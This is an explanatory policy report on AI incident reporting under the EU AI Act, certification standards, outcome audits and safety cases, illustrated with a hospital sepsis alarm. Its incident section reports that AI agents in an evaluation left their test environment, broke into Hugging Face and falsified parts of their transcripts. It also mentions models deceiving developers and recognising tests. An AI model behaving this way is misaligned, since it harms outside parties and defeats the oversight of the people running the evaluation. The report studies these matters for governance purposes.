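To check that, the hospital can again use a second language model as a grader. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81%. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4's verdict was consistent only 65% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but a hospital needs to know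 how often its grader is wrong about the hospital's letters.

Even a good grader gives misleading totals when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of discharge letters contain a serious error, and the grader flags 90% of these letters but also 5% of the good ones. The hospital writes 1,000 letters in about seven weeks. Of these, the grader flags 9 of the 10 bad letters and about 50 of the 990 good ones. The apparent error rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the number of flagged letters rises only from about 59 to 67, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

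If the hospital knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. The result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the hospital believed the rate was 4% instead of 5%, it would estimate that 2.2% of letters were bad.

Doctors can measure the false-flag rate by reading a random sample of flagged letters and counting how many are good. They can't easily measure the detection rate by sampling unflagged letters, because only about one of the 941 contains an error. It is quicker to take 100 good letters, delete an allergy or change a dose in each, and count how many the grader flags. The hospital should repeat this whenever a supplier changes the model behind the grader.

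## Reporting and correcting serious incidents

The hospital learns through monitoring how often its sepsis alarm fails. When a failure may have killed a patient, an authority must also be told within days, and someone must correct the fault before it harms anyone else.

### What counts as serious

Article 3(49) of the AI Act treats an incident or malfunction as serious if it causes one of these results, even indirectly:

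- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for comment in September 2025, describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the provider stated. It uses the OECD's term "hazard" for an event in which AI could cause harm. Safety engineers also call a failure a "near miss" if it would have hurt someone but for luck or another safeguard.

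| Term | Example from the hospital | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The alarm scores nobody for two hours, and no patient comes to harm | No |
| Hazard | Laboratory results often reach the model three hours late | No |
| Near miss | The alarm stays silent, but a nurse notices the sepsis in time | No |
| Serious incident | The alarm stays silent, and the patient dies for lack of treatment | Yes |

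Under the draft, serious harm to health includes a condition that prolongs a hospital stay, as a missed case of sepsis often does. The draft lists "misclassifications" as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so dozens of the alarm's 73 or so misses a year at this hospital might count as serious incidents. A vendor could argue that none of them is a malfunction, because an alarm that misses one case in five is performing as stated. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raised the question of how to assess the threshold uniformly, and the draft doesn't settle it.

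The draft sets a much higher threshold for breaches of fundamental rights. It would count only those that interfere significantly with these rights on a large scale, such as when recruitment software excludes candidates by ethnicity.

### Article 73 step by step

The provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the full procedure. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest deadline is 15 days in general, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which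 roughly means a breach that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

These limits run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Act doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness counts, and the draft's summary of the limits mentions only the provider's. It is safer to assume that awareness begins when the provider knows about the harm and knows that its system was in use. A provider might argue that awareness also requires knowing that its system led to the harm, since that link is part of the definition of a serious incident. But the outer limit would then be pointless, because a provider that knows of the link must already report immediately.

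Article 73 requires a provider to report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link between its system and the harm, but after a death the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The draft treats a failure as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. It also includes indirect causes. In one of its examples, a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, so a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors.

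A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, overwritten training data and edited logs. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so this rule needn't delay an urgent repair. The vendor should save a copy of the faulty version and its data, inform the authority and then release the fix. The authority has seven days from the report to take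 appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

Since the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, report to the Office instead. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the Office's new powers from 2 August 2026. The Office passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a US company with a representative in Ireland sells a hiring tool, built on its own model, that rejects women in Poland, the Irish authority will receive the information. The article doesn't mention the Polish authority, though Polish bodies that protect fundamental rights might still hear of the incident.

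For medical devices such as the sepsis alarm, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The vendor reports a death under EU device law instead.

### A start date in doubt and guidance still in draft

It isn't entirely clear when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives the original date of 2 August 2026. According to the preamble to the amendments, the European Union postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 may not cover any systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

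The guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2025, and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. The draft is still missing some examples, including the one for medical devices.

### How other regimes compare

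Companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the fixed time limits that the EU Code of Practice gives them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most capable models.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
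|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a reasonably likely link to a high-risk system; after a death, a suspected link | Provider to a national authority or the AI Office | 15 days; death, 10; infrastructure or widespread infringement, 2 |
| EU device law | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | Manufacturer to the device authority | 15 days; death or unexpected serious decline, 10; serious public health threat, 2 |
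| FDA device rules | Information suggesting that a device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to do so if it recurred | Manufacturer to the FDA; hospital to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | Manufacturer: 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection; hospital: 10 working days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident linked to the model, or a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model | Developer to the AI Office | Infrastructure, 2 days; cybersecurity, 5; death, 10; other harm, 15; then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
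| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The device rules cover some near misses, but Article 73 doesn't. If the alarm misses sepsis because of a fault but a nurse notices it, a US vendor may have to report the fault even though the patient recovered. SB 53 has the highest threshold. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed a company's data but injured nobody, the incident would not meet the condition on loss of control. It might meet the condition that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

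### The patient who died without an alert

In the earlier example, a patient died of sepsis after laboratory results reached the model three hours late. The ward doctor is the first to know of the death but has no particular reason to think of the alarm, because nobody notices an alarm that doesn't sound. Suppose events then run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The patient dies, and the doctor records sepsis as the cause |
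| 4 | Staff who review sepsis deaths find that the alarm never sounded |
| 5 | The hospital saves the log and data, then informs the vendor and the authority |
| 8 | The vendor reruns the model with the results it should have had, and the score crosses the alert threshold |

Under EU device law, the ten days run from the day the manufacturer became aware, so the vendor's deadline is day 15. The vendor should report sooner, because it has good reason to suspect a link by day 8 at the latest. If the same dates applied to software that ranks emergency calls, which can fall under Article 73, the deadline might instead be day 14 or even day 10, depending on whether the deployer's awareness counts and when it began.

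Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the vendor and the authority, with no exception for medical devices. Once that duty applies, the hospital may have to notify the authority of the death under the AI Act even though the vendor doesn't. This should cause little trouble, because the device regulator will normally be the authority for both laws. In the United States, the hospital would have ten working days to report the death, counted from when its medical staff had information that reasonably suggested the alarm might have contributed to it.

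The rerun on day 8 shows that the alarm would have sounded, but not that the patient would have lived. Suppose 20% of such patients die if staff treat them promptly, and 30% die if treatment starts six hours late. Of 100 patients treated late, 30 die, and 20 of those would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths is 10 in 30, or 33%. A delay is the probable cause of a death only if it more than doubles the risk, so a vendor that reported only when its alarm had probably caused the death would never report such a case. But a 33% chance is ample reason to suspect that the delay caused the death, so the vendor should report it.

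### When to switch the alarm off

Once Article 26 applies, a hospital must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. In EU product law, a product "presents a risk" if the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. One missed case doesn't prove that, since the hospital accepted that the alarm would miss one in five, but an unexplained miss is more worrying.

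Switching the alarm off also does harm. The hospital has seven sepsis cases a week. If the alarm flags 80% of them and early treatment prevents half of those, a week without it means about three more patients with sepsis. But nurses who trust a faulty alarm may check the patients it misses less closely than they would with no alarm.

If timestamps show which patients have old results, the hospital can limit the harm both from relying on the alarm and from switching it off. Nurses can ignore the alarm for those patients and check them by hand, while still using it for everyone else. If neither the hospital nor the vendor can tell who is affected, the hospital should switch the alarm off everywhere and add manual checks until one of them can.

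A faster laboratory feed would solve the problem at this hospital, but other hospitals with slow laboratories would still be at risk. The vendor should therefore warn every customer at once and add an on-screen message that appears when results are old. If a system doesn't conform to the AI Act, the Act will require its provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and to inform deployers. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to report the correction to the FDA. After the repair, the hospital should send the alarm deliberately late results and check that the warning appears.

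### Who disclosed what after the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and when from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified, and the data did not cover a small part of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported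 no important redactions beyond those they noted.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations, which could take weeks or months and would examine, for example, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

It is unclear how much the law required OpenAI to disclose. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the separate "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it. It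 adds that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about recent incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews article. In November the Commission asked them for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the regulator still had to ask for the number of incidents, the voluntary disclosures had probably left out some basic facts.

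### Why many harms go unreported

Good data on how many AI incidents go unreported are scarce, but hospitals have long underreported other kinds of harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' incident-reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff often hadn't recognised the events as something to report. They may find it even harder to recognise harm that occurs because an AI system failed to raise an alarm.

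Some harms are visible only in aggregate, because nobody can tell which patients were harmed. If the alarm's sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses 37 more cases a year. If each miss delays treatment by six hours, about 11 of these patients die instead of 7, at the death rates used above. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is one in three, but the chance that it caused at least one of the 11 is 1 − (2/3)¹¹, or about 99%.

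The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't require the provider to identify the victim, and the European Commission counts significant drops in accuracy as incidents or malfunctions. There is therefore a good argument that providers should report these drops, but Article 73 seems to be written for single events with a date. EU medical device law handles this better because manufacturers must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk.

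Discrimination is also hard for the people it harms to detect. If hiring software passes 20% of men and 12% of equally qualified women, 88 of every 100 women are rejected, 8 of whom would have passed at the men's rate. A rejected woman therefore has about a 9% chance of having lost out because of the bias, and little reason to suspect it. Finding the bias requires all the results, which usually only the employer or the vendor has.

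Overlapping rules add to the confusion. Suppose an attacker enters the hospital's network, copies patient records and disables the alarm, and a patient dies. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, the hospital would usually have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under data-protection law, the hospital would have 72 hours to report the stolen records to a different authority. The vendor would have ten days to report the death to a third authority. Since 11 September 2026, makers of many other digital products have also had to report severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

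Where another EU law already requires an equivalent report, the AI Act reduces duplication by limiting some reports to violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this to critical infrastructure, so the two-day limit for reporting infrastructure disruptions would cover very little. The Commission has promised to explain later how the reporting rules interact.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under US device rules, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, but a plaintiff's lawyer can still use it to find out what the company knew and when. Investigators may feel pressure too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern affected judgment calls in their drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

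### Confidential or public?

People report more problems when reporting is less likely to harm them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the information. The aviation regulator doesn't use these reports for enforcement, and it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about near misses.

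AI developers could use something similar. Constantin recounts that OpenAI, by its own report, saw models leave their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Other developers might have learned from a confidential warning in June. California's SB 53 partly meets this need by exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law and requiring the state to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

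Keeping incident reports secret can protect a nurse who reports honestly, but it can also hide a product's faults. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers file reports in a database hidden from the public. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme and released the data.

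*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the design of a reporting system as dependent on its purpose, which seems right. Near misses are useful mainly for learning, and staff will hide them if reports lead to punishment, so reports of them should go to a body that can't punish anyone. After a death, however, other hospitals need to know which product failed, and the family needs to know what happened. A regulator could publish the product's name, the version and the fault within weeks, without naming the nurse or the patient.

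## What audits and certificates show

Incident reports help a hospital only after a sepsis alarm has failed somewhere. Before buying an alarm, the hospital relies mostly on documents from the vendor. The vendor's sales staff may call all of these "certification", but they can come from four different kinds of examination.

| Examination | What the examiner looks at | Example for the sepsis alarm | What it leaves out |
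|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | How an organisation assigns work, makes decisions and checks itself | The vendor has a procedure for testing new versions | Whether any version works |
| Conformity assessment of a product | Whether the product meets legal requirements | The vendor's test results support the accuracy it declares | Conditions at a particular hospital |
| Audit of outcomes | What happened to the people a system dealt with | The alarm caught 80% of last year's cases in men and 74% in women | The reason for the difference, and how the next version will do |
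| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Laboratory results arrive in time, so the model sees current data | Dangers its writers didn't think of |

An excellent management system does not guarantee that a vendor's alarm is good. A small research group with no written procedures could build a very good alarm, though a buyer would have less reason to expect the next version to be good too.

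### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system covers. It then assesses its AI risks and the possible effects on individuals and society, and chooses measures to deal with them. An annex lists 38 reference controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation must justify each control it adopts or leaves out.

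A certifier normally examines the documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with specific ones for these certifiers. It covers what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers calculate audit time. Under the general rules, a certifier must wait at least two years after consulting on a management system before certifying it, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

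The general rules also forbid a certified company to put the certifier's mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself is certified. The vendor would break these rules by showing the mark on the alarm's screen.

A buyer should read the certificate's scope statement first, because a vendor with three products could seek certification only for the team that makes its bed-planning software and still truthfully put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website. The buyer should also check that a national accreditation body has approved the certifier, because unaccredited firms can also sell certificates.

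### EN 18286, the first standard with legal effect

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The standard has had legal effect since 14 October under Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

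The October 2025 draft from CEN-CENELEC shows how the standard is built, though some details may have changed before publication.

| Part of the draft | What the provider has to organise |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Identifying the legal requirements, setting the scope, a strategy for compliance, documents |
| Management responsibility | A quality policy, roles and authorities |
| Planning and support | Objectives, resources, staff competence, communication |
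| Product realisation | Risk, design, verification and validation, data, product documents |
| Operation and control | Suppliers, changes, monitoring, serious incidents, faults in compliance |
| Performance evaluation | Reviews and improvements |

The draft's annexes match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, so a company that already follows either can see what it still has to do. The draft also lets a provider build the requirements into an existing quality management system. The alarm's vendor probably has one because it makes medical devices.

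"Quality" in the draft means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. As Adam Leon Smith remarks, this surprises people who don't know regulatory quality systems and might expect the word to mean that the product is good.

The difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is partly one of purpose. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, the AI Act's article on quality management, because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and what the management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the vendor's contracts cap its liability at €50,000 per hospital, for example, a missed case of sepsis is a small risk to the vendor's objectives but a grave one to the patient. ISO/IEC 42001 does require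 companies to assess effects on individuals, but it leaves them more freedom over how to respond. Smith adds that a harmonised standard can't let a provider choose from a list of controls the way ISO/IEC 42001 does.

The presumption of conformity covers Article 17, so it helps the vendor show that it has proper procedures for managing risk, testing, handling data, monitoring and reporting incidents. It does not help show that the alarm itself is good enough. In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, but an authority could hardly hold this omission against a provider, since the Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited it.

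The companion standards would fill most of the gap. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management (prEN 18228), human oversight (prEN 18229-3) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) as still under development, along with the logging draft. Standards on data quality and robustness were also unfinished in October 2026. The Commission had pressed for the "long-overdue" work a year earlier, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

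Part of the difficulty is the kind of standard the law needs. The European Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts in February 2025, and they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Their checklist requires reproducible tests, no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources. These criteria work well for a bicycle helmet, which a tester can strike with a known force. EN 18286 can't really limit itself to product requirements, because Article 17 is about the company. The draft standard has one clause on resources and another on competence.

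### From a certified vendor to a safe alarm

A hospital manager who sees the vendor's certificate might conclude that the alarm on the ward is safe. This reasoning assumes that the standard captures the risks that matter, that the auditor would have noticed if the vendor had departed from the standard, and that the audit covered the same alarm that is on the ward.

EN 18286 may name the risks a vendor must address without setting limits on them. A vendor can follow the process correctly by identifying missed sepsis as a risk, documenting it and reviewing it twice a year, and still decide that 60% sensitivity is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as only "one of the first building blocks", with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging to follow. But it also says in the same announcement that the standard "changes everything", and a busy manager is more likely to remember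 that claim than the qualification.

Auditors work from samples, so they can miss problems. Suppose a vendor released 200 software updates last year and skipped its own tests for 10 of them. An auditor who picks 10 release files at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of those 10. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would need to read 51 files. Both figures assume that the vendor has not falsified the files.

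The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, while the company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits, and the company's staff hid the silicone before the inspectors came. French officials found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had used the implants in hundreds of thousands of women. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the device law then in force did not generally oblige notified bodies (certifiers such as TÜV) to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, unless they had evidence of a problem. Newer EU rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

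An auditor with a reason to please the client may report falsely without being deceived. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Factory emissions are also easier to check a second time than the quality of a risk assessment. Still, the conflict of interest remains under ISO/IEC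 42006, which improves what auditors know but leaves the client to choose and pay the certifier.

Even an honest and independent auditor can miss faults when given too little access to a system. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults that the system's internal workings, training data or design documents would reveal. A list of the inputs to Epic's sepsis model, for example, would have shown that it relied on doctors' antibiotic orders. Developers reply that wider access endangers trade secrets and security. That risk is better handled by having auditors work on the developer's premises, under contract, than by denying them access.

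The remaining assumption is that the alarm on the ward matches the audited one. The EN 18286 draft has clauses on changes and monitoring, which are a reasonable safeguard when the vendor makes the change. But the vendor's quality system doesn't control the hospital's laboratory. If laboratory results arrive three hours late, nurses are using the alarm in conditions that no auditor of the vendor saw.

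A certificate doesn't prove that a system is safe, but it can still be some evidence of safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) compared American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work, with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces already had fewer injuries before certification, and afterwards had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than they otherwise would have. There seems to be no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 yet, and one would be harder to do because nobody counts harm from AI systems the way governments count workplace injuries.

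### New York's audits of hiring software

An audit of outcomes avoids some of these problems by examining what a system did. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to require such audits. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

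The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software passes 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it doesn't examine whether the people who passed were good at the job.

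Few employers published an audit report or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law or wasn't covered by it, which is what the paper's title refers to.

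In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the department that enforces the city's law on hiring tools. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. When the state auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about such tools, three in four calls didn't reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

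Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. They also concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt.

New York's experience is better evidence about scope and enforcement than about outcome audits themselves. The calculation is simple and informative when somebody does it, but the law let employers decide whether they needed an audit, and the city rarely checked.

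### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case starts from a conclusion about a particular use and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. Makers of trains, oil platforms and nuclear plants have written them for decades. One for the hospital might claim that general wards are safer with the alarm than without it, and support this with four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
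| The model catches at least 80% of cases before treatment starts | Test on last year's 365 cases |
| Laboratory results reach it within an hour | A month of timestamps |
| Nurses examine flagged patients promptly | Logs and a sample of observed shifts |
| Nurses don't neglect patients without an alert | Comparison of routine checks before and after |

The data in the second row would probably have saved the patient who died. Neither the vendor's certificate nor its conformity assessment would have led anyone to collect those timestamps.

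If each of the four claims is 90% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reader who finds each row convincing may not notice how much less certain the four are together.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) groups arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it weakens as models become more capable. The trustworthiness argument is harder to support because some models recognise when they are being tested.

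A safety case also depends on people who want to know whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the defence ministry had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire and left about 40% of the hazards open. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short. The hospital could also pay someone to write the opposing case, that the alarm will harm patients.

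### Who should write standards about rights?

Most harmonised standards cover matters such as the strength of a cable, but those for the AI Act also have to protect fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were writing these standards behind closed doors. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

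European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people get. The Commission had told campaigners that it was not responsible for what these bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

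In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but held that it can't interfere with technical content. Seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote. The Commission refused the proposed transparency rules for three main reasons. It said that drafts and minutes aren't law until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It also said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise.

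A committee without engineers would write bad standards, so the last reason is a good one for letting them take part, but not for keeping participants' identities from the public. The committee's code of conduct currently forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

Published figures on the committee's membership differ. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) wrote that industry was still the majority of participants. A year later it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 16% of the campaigners' sample came from academia and 9% from civil society. These figures may all be accurate, depending on who answered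 and whether a consultant with corporate clients counts as independent. Outsiders can't tell, because even the committee's internal platform lists experts only with the national body that appointed them.

A seat on the committee doesn't guarantee much influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and receives about €366,000 a year in EU money for all its standards work. Yet in slides for a January 2026 seminar (ETUC, 2026), it complains that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National standards bodies cast the votes, and the unions don't have the 34 experts they would need to lobby the body in each country. They can submit a formal opinion, but they say it has "limited teeth". Small firms have done better, and their association chairs the group that developed EN 18286.

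After the February reply, European Ombudsman Anjinho still thought important issues were unresolved. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled in favour of public access to finished standards but had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's November call for more openness doesn't bind the Commission.

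How openly a technical committee works is a separate question from whether it should interpret rights at all. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory calls the delegation of public policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic". The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, similarly insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights. The Commission points to its review of each standard before it is cited, the public consultation on each draft, and the power of member states and the European Parliament to object afterwards.

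The sepsis alarm shows why a purely technical standard is hard to write. Suppose 5% of older patients and 2% of younger ones develop sepsis, and the alarm is as accurate as the vendor claims in both groups. Then, as at the two hospitals with those rates, 30% of alerts for older patients are correct, but only 14% of alerts for younger patients are. If the vendor raises the threshold for younger patients until their alerts are equally reliable, the alarm will miss more of their cases. A standard on bias can require equal detection or equally reliable alerts, but a vendor generally can't deliver both, so choosing between them means deciding who bears the errors.

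If the committee doesn't choose a measure, each vendor will choose one privately, which is hardly more democratic than leaving the choice to the committee. It would be better for the Commission or the legislature to choose the measure in public for each kind of use, and for the committee to specify how to calculate it. The AI Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

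### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems. A company without a quality management system pays more. A 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, or €550,000 to €687,000 in total over five years. A vendor with ten products can spread that total at roughly €55,000 to €69,000 per product, but a start-up with one product has to recover all of it from that product.

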